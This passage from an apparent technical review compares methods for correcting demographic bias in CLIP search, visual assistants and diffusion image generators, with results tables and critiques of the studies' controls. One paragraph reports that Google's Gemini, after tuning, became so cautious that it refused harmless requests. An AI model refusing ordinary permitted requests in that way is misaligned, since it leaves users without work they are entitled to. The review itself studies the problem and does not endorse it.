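The researchers mostly used α = 0.6. Unlike the first step, the second needs group labels, and its cut-off is crude, because a feature active for 91% of the women and 89% of the men would count as specific to women. The training data matters too. With CelebA, the method found a "female" feature that also responded to a hairstyle.

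The table gives gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace pictures on a smaller CLIP model. The scores for projection and SANER come from earlier papers, and projection's score for stereotype words covers the top 500 pictures instead.

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotype words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Learned prefix | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
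| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| DeBiasLens, image encoder | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| DeBiasLens, both encoders | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.103 |

Editing the text encoder gave the lowest scores for adjectives and stereotype words, but BendVLM did better for occupations and SANER for activities. On a larger CLIP model, editing the image encoder worked better than editing the text encoder, lowering the score for stereotype words from 0.300 to 0.112 rather than 0.212. A user would have to test both encoders. The researchers did not run the simpler corrections on the larger model.

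The text encoder's scores are probably a little better than they should be, because the researchers chose α partly by its effect on the same FairFace test. For adjectives, an α of 0.6 gave the lowest skew of the seven values they tried, while full strength gave a skew of 0.132. The benefit still carried over to two other image collections, where average MaxSkew fell from 0.182 to 0.121, compared with 0.145 for the learned prefix.

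### How much of the drop comes from the chosen features?

An and colleagues also switched off random features in the smaller model's image encoder. These are the MaxSkew scores at full strength (α = 1). The scores for the unmodified model are calculated from changes that the paper reports elsewhere.

| Bias measured | Unmodified | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
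|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.219 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Age | 1.012 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.878 |
| Race | 0.622 | 0.576 | 0.568 | 0.630 | 0.435 |

Random features produced 99% of the drop in gender skew, so nearly all of it came from passing the pictures through the autoencoder. For age and race, random features produced 39% and 25% of the drop. At the usual strength of 0.6, the shares were 98% for gender, 30% for age and 19% for race. The researchers conclude that their chosen features consistently reduce skew more than random ones. For gender, however, the difference is 0.001 at full strength, and they do not report how much the random results varied.

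Switching off the age features lowered gender skew more than switching off the gender features did. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the two attributes, as 10 of the 25 age features they examined also leaned towards one gender. Switching off features for all three attributes at the usual strength lowered skew by 0.11 for gender, 0.20 for age and 0.12 for race. By contrast, projection and BendVLM reduced gender skew but raised race skew in one of Gerych and colleagues' tests.

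Reconstruction alone makes search results more balanced. The researchers argue that this happens because each picture activates a different set of features, so gender no longer lies along one direction shared by all the reconstructed vectors. But a classifier could still predict gender from these vectors with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 95.9% from the originals. If the classifier was linear, as seems likely, it must have used a shared direction.

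A simpler explanation is that the vectors lost information of every kind. The less an embedding distinguishes between faces, the closer a search comes to a random selection, which in FairFace has a MaxSkew near 0. Accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1% at full strength. That drop overstates the damage to searches for faces, because the autoencoder was trained only on faces. At a strength of 0.6, accuracy was 97.5%, so a general loss of information is a less convincing explanation there.

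The evidence is more encouraging for the text encoder, which gave the best results. An and colleagues found that switching off its gender features had almost no effect on skew for other attributes, such as age. General damage to the encoder would probably have changed that skew too.

Gender may also be spread too widely for two features to capture it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained a linear classifier to predict gender from CLIP's embeddings of FairFace pictures, removed the direction it used, and repeated this. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.9% after one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. Classifiers for race and age remained about as accurate as before. Replacing the 100 of the 512 coordinates that were most predictive of gender lowered accuracy only to 94.0%.

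Zhao and colleagues did not test autoencoder features, and information that a classifier can recover does not necessarily influence search results. Still, their experiment suggests that removing several directions is a low-compute alternative to try before training an autoencoder. Switching off more features may not have the same effect, since An and colleagues found that switching off every feature that passed their test worked no better than switching off the top one for each group.

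### Switching features off in visual assistants

An and colleagues also attached autoencoders to the image encoders of two visual assistants and gave them the questions about traits, skills and occupations that Girrbach and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of items with a significant gender difference for LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with its score on MME, a general benchmark:

| Strength (α) | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MME |
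|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 70% | 71% | 35% | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 62% | 33% | 1,454 |
| 1.0 | 55% | 29% | 23% | 1,152 |

At the usual strength, the correction was harmless but had little effect. It worked better for InternVL2-8B, reducing the share of items with a gender difference by 40–50% while lowering the MME score by about 4%. Full fine-tuning had reduced InternVL2-8B's bias for skills and occupations more than the correction did, but it lowered MME scores by an average of 17% across the five assistants that Girrbach and colleagues corrected.

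The answers also changed in the right direction. In an example from An and colleagues' slides, InternVL2 was asked whether accountant would be a better fit for the person pictured. Its figure for "unsure" rose from 31.3% to 63.2%, while "no" fell from 68.3% to 36.0%. However, a less detailed representation of the picture could have the same effect, and the researchers report no test with random features for the assistants.

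One set of results suggests the choice of features may not have mattered. On a benchmark where "cannot be determined" is often the right answer, switching off the gender features at full strength raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.83% to 87.87% on questions about gender, and from 43.11% to 48.51% on questions about age. The paper reports the same two improved scores for switching off the age features. Either someone copied the results from one table to the other, or the improvement came from the autoencoder and not from the chosen features.

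### Turning features up and down

SEM, which Guimard and colleagues published in March 2026, edits CLIP's text embeddings and adjusts every feature by degrees. It gives each feature two scores. The bias score is the one described earlier for "male", taken for whichever group scores highest. The content score measures the feature's relevance to the query:

content score = share of neutral captions that activate the feature less than the query does

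The two scores determine a multiplier M, and the feature's activation then moves towards or away from its usual level:

M = (1 + content score − bias score)²

new activation = M × old activation + (1 − M) × median activation on neutral captions

The decoder then turns the new activations back into an embedding. Three examples with invented numbers show the effect on the query "a photo of a doctor". In each, the query activates the feature at 0.5, and the median for neutral captions is 0.1.

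| Feature | Content score | Bias score | M | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "male", moderately relevant | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| "male", highly relevant | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| "medicine" | 1.00 | 0.2 | 3.24 | 1.40 |

The second row shows that the formula corrects the strongest stereotypes least. If the word "doctor" activates the "male" feature unusually strongly, the feature gets a high content score and hardly changes.

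Leaving out the content score would avoid this, and the researchers tested that version, with M = (1 − bias score)². On the smaller CLIP model, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.320 to 0.215 on UTKFace but rose slightly on FairFace. In a test on bird photographs, where the background is a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy fell from 43.3% to 8.1%. Much of SEM's effect evidently comes from strengthening the relevant features.

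SEM has three versions. One uses phrases that name the groups, such as "a photo of a man". Another uses only paraphrases of the query by a language model, and sets M to the square of the content score. The third uses both. These are the MaxSkew scores for stereotype words and the top 500 FairFace pictures:

| Correction | Gender, smaller CLIP | Gender, larger CLIP | Race, smaller CLIP | Race, larger CLIP |
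|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| SEM, paraphrases | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| Projection | 0.521 | 0.164 | 0.818 | 0.783 |
| SEM, group phrases | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.596 | 0.206 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| SEM, both | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.749 | 0.624 |
| BendVLM | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.577 |
| BendVLM with SEM | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.436 | 0.436 |

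Projection is most fairly compared with the group-phrase version of SEM, because the two need similar information from the user. Projection halved gender skew on the larger model, where SEM barely reduced it, but made it much worse on the smaller one. When the same tests on UTKFace are included, projection raised MaxSkew in six of eight cases, by up to 0.175, while SEM raised it in two, by at most 0.026. Projection did better on CelebA, where it lowered the smaller model's gender skew for stereotype words from 0.555 to 0.382, while SEM lowered it to 0.496. SEM is therefore safer for someone who can't test the result, but it isn't always more effective.

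BendVLM, which uses labelled photographs, reduced skew far more than SEM alone. Running it on SEM's embeddings instead of the originals improved 24 of the 28 measures in the main tests.

SEM's clearest advantage is in classification. The table shows worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair in CelebA and for the photographs of birds:

| Correction | Hair, smaller CLIP | Hair, larger CLIP | Birds, smaller CLIP | Birds, larger CLIP |
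|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| SEM, paraphrases | 61.0% | 74.4% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Projection | 60.9% | 78.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| SEM, group phrases | 70.9% | 82.4% | 43.0% | 63.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 61.9% | 81.4% | 37.1% | 48.2% |
| SEM, both | 71.8% | 82.0% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| BendVLM | 68.4% | 76.2% | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| BendVLM with SEM | 74.7% | 82.7% | 63.6% | 74.1% |

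SEM's largest gains are for birds, which shows that it helps with misleading cues in general more than with stereotypes about people. For hair colour, the version with both kinds of text gained 10.6 points on the smaller model and 4.0 on the larger one.

Guimard and colleagues ran the paraphrase version without its edit, passing the median activations of the paraphrases straight to the decoder. On FairFace, this gave lower MaxSkew than the full method for both attributes and both models. For gender on the smaller model, MaxSkew was 0.243 without the edit and 0.269 with it. The edit did help classification, raising worst-group accuracy for birds on the larger model from 35.7% to 52.3%. They did not edit random features, and the paper has no test of the group-phrase version without its edit.

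SEM also keeps more of a query's meaning than projection does. After projection, the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a female doctor" had an average cosine similarity of 0.415 with the original embedding of "a photo of a doctor". With SEM, the average was 0.878, although in this test SEM received the neutral phrase as a guide to what was relevant. SEM also raised the cosine similarity between the male and female versions of each phrase from 0.956 to 0.974. The researchers count this as a success, but it is a drawback for queries that mention gender on purpose.

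### Using features to find a better direction

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use features to improve projection. Their method, Select-and-Project, corrects picture embeddings:

1. Pass labelled photographs of men and women through an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Keep the 16 whose activations differ most between the two groups.
2. Train a linear classifier to guess gender from these 16 activations, which gives each feature a weight w.
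3. Add up the directions e that the autoencoder's encoder uses to detect the features:

v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₆e₁₆

4. Project v out of every picture's embedding.

The researchers' explanation is that autoencoders rarely learn a pure "male" feature and instead learn mixtures such as "human and male" and "human and female". Switching off both also removes other information, such as hair. The classifier gives the two features opposite signs, so their shared "human" part largely cancels out.

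The table shows KL divergence for gender on the smaller CLIP model. A value of 0 means balanced results. Ordinary masking subtracts the selected features' contributions from the embedding. The projection scores come from Gerych and colleagues.

| Correction | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| Ordinary masking | 0.260 | 0.057 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| Projection | 0.071 | 0.340 |
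| Calibrated projection | 0.059 | 0.426 |
| BendVLM | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| BendVLM with Select-and-Project | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Ordinary masking more than doubled the bias on CelebA, to 0.260 with a margin of error of 0.154, when the researchers masked features that a linear classifier relied on. But when they masked the features that Select-and-Project uses, the bias was 0.061, which is lower than Select-and-Project's own score.

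The advantage of Select-and-Project is that it damages the embeddings less than masking does. The researchers measured how well the corrected embeddings could rank pictures by hair colour for the group with the worst results, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.755 without a correction, 0.752 with Select-and-Project and 0.528 with masking of the same features. The paper's claim of a more than threefold improvement over standard masking is based on masking's worst result.

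Bărbălau and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder was necessary. A gender direction learned directly from the image embeddings gave a KL divergence of 0.146 on CelebA, which is worse than no correction. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's features helped find a better direction. They suggest that limiting the classifier to 16 features stops it from relying on coincidences in the photographs. On CelebA, however, ordinary projection did slightly better than the feature-based method using only a few phrases, and BendVLM did far better on both datasets using its own labelled photographs.

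### Picking features by their descriptions

*debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to correct a visual assistant with autoencoder features. The researchers took existing autoencoders for Gemma 2, the language model inside PaliGemma 2, and picked 12 features with descriptions such as "terms related to gender dynamics and equity". They then added a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracted it, using five methods and a range of strengths.

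VisoGender tests whether a model can choose the caption with the right pronoun for each of about 700 photographs of people at work. Editing the extracted concepts raised accuracy by 3 to 16 percentage points, in the best case from 54.6% to 70.9%. Prompts that asked for a fair answer made no difference.

These gains are weak evidence that the features work as described. For each test, the researchers report the best combination of feature, method and strength, and with so many combinations some would do well by luck. They did not try random features for comparison. The same feature helped in some tests when they added it and in others when they subtracted it, which is hard to reconcile with its description. In two tests with misleading questions, the correction also overshot, so an assistant that had been much more accurate for men became more accurate for women.

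The paper's check of the benchmarks has held up better. Sasse and colleagues ran several benchmarks without pictures and found that assistants could answer much of two of them, PATA and VLStereoSet, from the text alone. On PATA, which asks an assistant to choose between flattering and offensive captions, one version of LLaVA scored at least 98 out of 100 without the pictures and between 93 and 95 with them. On VLStereoSet, which offers a stereotyped caption and one that contradicts the stereotype, adding the pictures changed the bias scores only modestly. On UTKFace, by contrast, the same LLaVA model's score for guessing age rose from 8 to 74 with the pictures. The objection applies to PATA's captions, not its photographs, which researchers also use with other text to test CLIP.

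### Which correction to use

The choice of method depends mostly on what information is available. If there are labelled photographs, BendVLM is the best starting point, and adding either SEM or Select-and-Project usually improves it. If there are only phrases that name the groups, SEM is less likely than projection to worsen the results. Training an autoencoder is a minor obstacle, though every new model needs its own.

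The evidence for the extracted concepts themselves is more mixed. Comparisons with random features show that these concepts matter for age and race in CLIP's image encoder, but hardly at all for gender, the attribute these studies test most.

| Method | Information needed | Change in gender bias | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | Captions, group labels | MaxSkew 0.325 to 0.081, smaller CLIP | Autoencoder; accuracy on easy pictures 99.1% to 98.5% | Random features, reported for the image encoder |
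| SEM, group phrases | Captions, group phrases | MaxSkew 0.346 to 0.277, smaller CLIP; 0.326 to 0.298, larger | Autoencoder | Parts of the formula removed |
| Select-and-Project | Pictures, labelled photographs | KL 0.114 to 0.079, CelebA; 0.130 to 0.048, FairFace | Autoencoder; almost no loss on hair colour | Direction learned without an autoencoder |
| debiaSAE | Ready-made autoencoders, feature descriptions | VisoGender accuracy up 3 to 16 points | Search over many settings; sometimes reverses the bias | Fairness prompts |
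| Projection | Group phrases | MaxSkew 0.346 to 0.521, smaller CLIP; 0.326 to 0.164, larger | Little computing; loses gender where the query mentions it | – |
| BendVLM | Labelled photographs, language model | MaxSkew 0.346 to 0.105, smaller CLIP; 0.326 to 0.080, larger | Extra work for every query | – |
| BendVLM with SEM | All that the two methods need | MaxSkew 0.346 to 0.092, smaller CLIP; 0.326 to 0.087, larger | Both costs | BendVLM alone |

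## What has corrected stereotypes in image generators?

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and run a denoising network for perhaps 20 to 50 steps. At each step, the network uses an embedding of the prompt to predict a cleaner picture. A correction can therefore change the prompt, its embedding, the denoising network's activations or the model's weights.

It isn't clear which correction method is best. *LightFair* (2025) measured gender bias at two points in Stable Diffusion and found that the text encoder introduced bias and the denoising network amplified it. Correcting the text alone would be enough only if the denoising network added no bias of its own.

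### Adding diversity to the prompt

The simplest correction adds people's gender or ethnicity to prompts that don't specify them. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it would diversify DALL-E 2's results for such prompts. In December 2023, Derek Leben obtained instructions for GPT-4 to specify each person's gender and ancestry in image descriptions, giving different ancestries equal probability, but the rule was gone a month later.

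Such a rule treats a request for "a doctor" the same as a request for people from a place or period where nearly everyone belonged to one group. Google made this mistake with its Gemini assistant. In February 2024, it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after what *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a public backlash over historically inaccurate images. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range was inappropriate. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Because Google's explanation refers to tuning, the correction may not have worked through the prompt, but any correction that ignores context can cause the same error.

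According to Popular AI, OpenAI's March 2025 document on the safety of its image generator warned that the people shown might not match a particular culture or region, and said the system should follow users' explicit preferences. OpenAI aimed for a broader range of people rather than equal shares. The document states a policy and doesn't show how often the system gets the context right.

Rewriting prompts can cause other problems. In an experiment where 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images, automatic prompt revision reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. That figure is for revision in general, not for adding diversity terms. Urman and colleagues found that revision can also add cultural stereotypes.

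### Guidance and fine-tuning

*Fair Diffusion* leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the steps that turn noise into a picture. Many generators already exaggerate the effect of the prompt at each step:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Fair Diffusion supplements the prompt by steering the image towards or away from a concept that the operator describes in words, such as "woman". The operator can vary this instruction from picture to picture to get the desired mix.

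Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, retrain part of the model instead. A classifier estimates which groups appear in generated pictures, and training moves their distribution towards a chosen target, which can be unequal. In one experiment, they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race. Gender bias fell substantially even when they trained only five vectors added to the prompt.

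Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, compared both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 images for each of eight occupations. CLIP labelled the gender of the people shown. The table gives the share of images showing the gender that the unmodified model under-represents:

| Occupation | Under-represented gender | Unmodified | Fair Diffusion | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
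| Chief executive | Women | 3.0% | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Doctor | Women | 8.1% | 50.2% | 19.8% |
| Pilot | Women | 15.0% | 73.9% | 26.0% |
| Technician | Women | 0.7% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Fashion designer | Men | 7.8% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Librarian | Men | 19.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% |
| Teacher | Men | 22.2% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Nurse | Men | 0.7% | 16.2% | 20.8% |
| Average distance from 50% | | 40.3 points | 16.7 points | 26.4 points |

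Fair Diffusion was much better at adding women than at adding men. In the four occupations where the unmodified model showed mostly men, Fair Diffusion raised women's average share to 56%. In the other four, it raised men's average share to only 25%.

### Scaling features in the denoising network

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced DiffLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that determine a person's apparent group. It works on the middle layer of the denoising network:

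1. Train the autoencoder on the layer's activations. For Stable Diffusion, this took 100,000 generated pictures and produced 5,120 features.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the person's group from the layer's activations.
3. Score each feature by how much it contributes to the classifier's prediction, and keep the 30 with the highest scores.
4. For each batch of pictures, choose a group at random and multiply the activations of its features by a fixed factor, such as 1.4 for gender.

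The score in the third step is

score = (s − s′) × average of ∂F/∂s on the way from s′ to s

Here, s is the feature's activation, s′ is a baseline such as zero, and F is the classifier's probability for the group. The average is taken while all the features move together from their baselines to their actual values.

DiffLens then adds only the effect of the edit to the original activations:

new activations = old activations + decoder × (edited features − original features)

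If nobody edits a feature, the picture stays exactly the same. This avoids the problem in An and colleagues' correction for CLIP, where reconstruction alone changed the results.

The researchers tested DiffLens on portraits of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, 500 of each. They measured how far the mix of people was from equal shares. For gender, a distance of 0.564 means about 90% of the people belong to one gender, and 0.046 means about 53%. Latent Direction, one of the methods they compared, learns a single direction for each group in the same layer without an autoencoder.

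| Correction | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 114–129 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99–120 |

FID measures how much the set of generated pictures differs from a set of real portraits, so a lower score is better. A more varied set of faces can improve the score even if no individual picture looks better. The age result may also be an unfair measure of the fine-tuned model, since Shen and colleagues did not aim for equal age groups.

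DiffLens did best for gender, but the simpler Latent Direction was about as good for age and much better for race. Fine-tuning nearly matched DiffLens for gender, although it had left a large imbalance in Gaintseva and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues asked for "a face of" a worker, while Gaintseva and colleagues asked for "a photo of" one. If small changes in wording matter that much, DiffLens's results for portraits may not hold for full scenes.

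The researchers report no control with random features. The closest test is an experiment on a generator of celebrity faces that takes no prompt, which shows that the choice of features matters. Picking features by how active they were raised the gender imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303, while picking them by their scores lowered it to 0.002. The autoencoder also helped, because scoring and editing the layer's original neurons left an imbalance of 0.072 and gave worse pictures (an FID of 42 instead of 32). But a learned direction without an autoencoder did almost as well as DiffLens, with an imbalance of 0.003 and an FID of 30.

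### Shifting the text embedding

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, use an autoencoder on the text encoder instead. They train it on 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtract the average features of the women's biographies from those of the men's. For an occupation not on the list, they combine the differences for the listed ones, giving more weight to those most similar to it. They then shift the embedding of the occupation word:

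shift = γ × decoder × (average features for men − average features for women)

γ is a small negative number. As written, the formula shifts every occupation towards women, including nursing.

The autoencoder may also contribute little. Its decoder only scales and adds directions, so the shift is proportional to the difference between the average reconstructed embeddings for men and women. If the reconstructions are accurate, that difference is nearly the same as a concept direction calculated from the original embeddings. The paper does not test this simpler method, which works without the autoencoder.

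The measured gains are small. The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations and calculated the average share of the more common gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830. With ten pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 62%, because few sets would split five to five.

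Wu and colleagues report no control with random features, but they did test a variant that replaced the difference between men and women with their average, which does not contrast the two genders. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this variant scored 84.9%, so most of the small gain disappeared. On versions 1.5 and 2.1, it scored within half a point of the full method, which suggests that much of the effect there had little to do with the gender difference. The largest gain was on SDXL, at over six points, but a standard measure of picture quality and variety fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

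### Choosing where and when to intervene

Two methods published in July 2026 also edit activations, but use directions learned from prompts that name the groups. Neither needs a sparse autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues designed FairFlow for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which process text and picture together throughout the denoising network. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, started both from the same noise, and replaced the first prompt's activations with the second's, one layer at a time. They chose to intervene at the layers where this brought the first picture closest to the second, four in FLUX.1 and six in Stable Diffusion 3. They then trained a direction for each of these layers and added it during the early denoising steps.

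FairFlow's fairness score runs from 0, when every person belongs to one group, to 1 for equal shares. For gender, half of the score is the share of the less common group. This study does have a control for the choice of layers, on Stable Diffusion 3:

| Intervention | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
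| Chosen layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Applying the trained directions at random layers still produced 65–72% of the improvement, so choosing layers helps, but the directions themselves seem to account for most of it. Even with the chosen layers, the gender score was 0.597, which corresponds to a share of only about 30% for the less common gender. A direction calculated as a simple difference between activations scored 0.090 for gender, which was no improvement, so the extra training was necessary at least in this case.

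EquiSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues, works on the cross-attention layers, where the picture's activations take in information from the prompt. It first checks whether the prompt specifies a gender. If not, it removes the gender directions from the activations and adds the direction for a randomly chosen gender. In the test with eight occupations, the average distance from 50% fell to 5.1 points, compared with 16.7 for Fair Diffusion and 26.4 for fine-tuning. Balancing gender, race, age and body type together also worked on SDXL, where the gender distance fell from 38.1 points to 1.2. Body type improved less, from 31.7 points to 16.2.

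EquiSteer has the best results for balancing gender across a range of occupations, although these results come from its own developers. The results are evidence for intervening inside the model, but not for extracting concepts with an autoencoder. Neither EquiSteer nor FairFlow was compared with DiffLens.

### Picture quality and prompts that specify people

Internal methods also seem to preserve quality better. With EquiSteer, Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures matched their prompts as well as before, and their distance from real photographs hardly changed (from 0.532 to 0.519). The distance rose to 0.586 with Fair Diffusion and to 0.783 with fine-tuning.

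In Chen and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion balanced gender slightly better than FairFlow, but its quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484, while FairFlow's was 0.739. Fair Diffusion's settings may have been too strong for this model. When Chakraborty and colleagues used Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a different purpose, with settings adjusted for that model, the match between pictures and prompts hardly changed.

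A correction should also keep the gender that a prompt specifies, as in "a photo of a male nurse". With EquiSteer's check on the prompt, about 99% of pictures showed the requested gender. Without the check, the figures were about 89% for prompts specifying women and 73% for those specifying men. In Wu and colleagues' test, their method almost always kept the requested gender. By contrast, Chuang and colleagues' projection of the text embedding gave the wrong gender for 99.6% of prompts specifying women on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for 15.4% on version 2.1.

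Prompts that specify a historical period are harder to handle. EquiSteer's check measures how strongly a prompt is associated with men or women, using explicit prompts such as "a male doctor" to set the threshold. Like SANER and BendVLM, it cannot distinguish a factual association from a stereotype. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could adjust FairFlow's strength for prompts where facts matter. The main experiments on these internal methods do not include historical prompts, so they do not show that the methods would have avoided Gemini's mistake.

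### Posture, clothing and age

A set of images can show equal numbers of men and women and still portray them in stereotyped ways. Some of the gender features DiffLens found correspond to short hair and moustaches, but others correspond to a side pose or a lowered head. Shi and colleagues link these poses to conventions in how photographers portray men. Increasing the "male" features to balance the number of men and women could therefore make the men's poses more stereotyped. The study does not measure whether this happens.

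Chakraborty and colleagues tested corrections for this kind of bias with the paired prompts from their audit. They added up the differences in posture, activity, framing and objects that appear only when the prompt names an occupation. The table shows how much of this gap remained:

| Correction | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the prompt | 84% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
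| Fair Diffusion | 129% | 71% | 105% | 88% |
| Early averaging | 38% | 28% | 42% | 40% |

The researchers told Fair Diffusion which stereotyped details to counteract in each occupation. It exceeded 100% on two generators because it reversed some differences instead of removing them, for example by making the man pose while the woman worked.

Early averaging, the researchers' own method, works because a generator settles the layout of a picture in the first steps. During those steps, the program averages the network's predictions for "a man" and "a woman" in the job, then continues with the requested gender alone. At least 95% of the pictures showed the requested gender, and generating them took about 1.2 times as much computation. When the program instead followed one randomly chosen gender in the early steps, the gap on FLUX.1 shrank about as much as with averaging, but only 76% of the pictures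 showed the requested gender.

This method needs no autoencoder, labelled photographs or list of concepts, though the audit's concept list was useful for evaluating it. The researchers did not test DiffLens, FairFlow or EquiSteer, because those methods are meant to change who appears when the prompt does not specify gender. It is therefore unknown whether internal methods reduce stereotyped posture or make it worse.

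Early averaging made women 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to appear at work, depending on the generator, and men 2 to 6 points less likely. It had less effect on details that form later. Differences in expression, clothing and accessories fell by only 13–28%, and the age gap between men and women fell by 29–40%. Jewellery that appeared only on the woman became slightly more common in all four generators.
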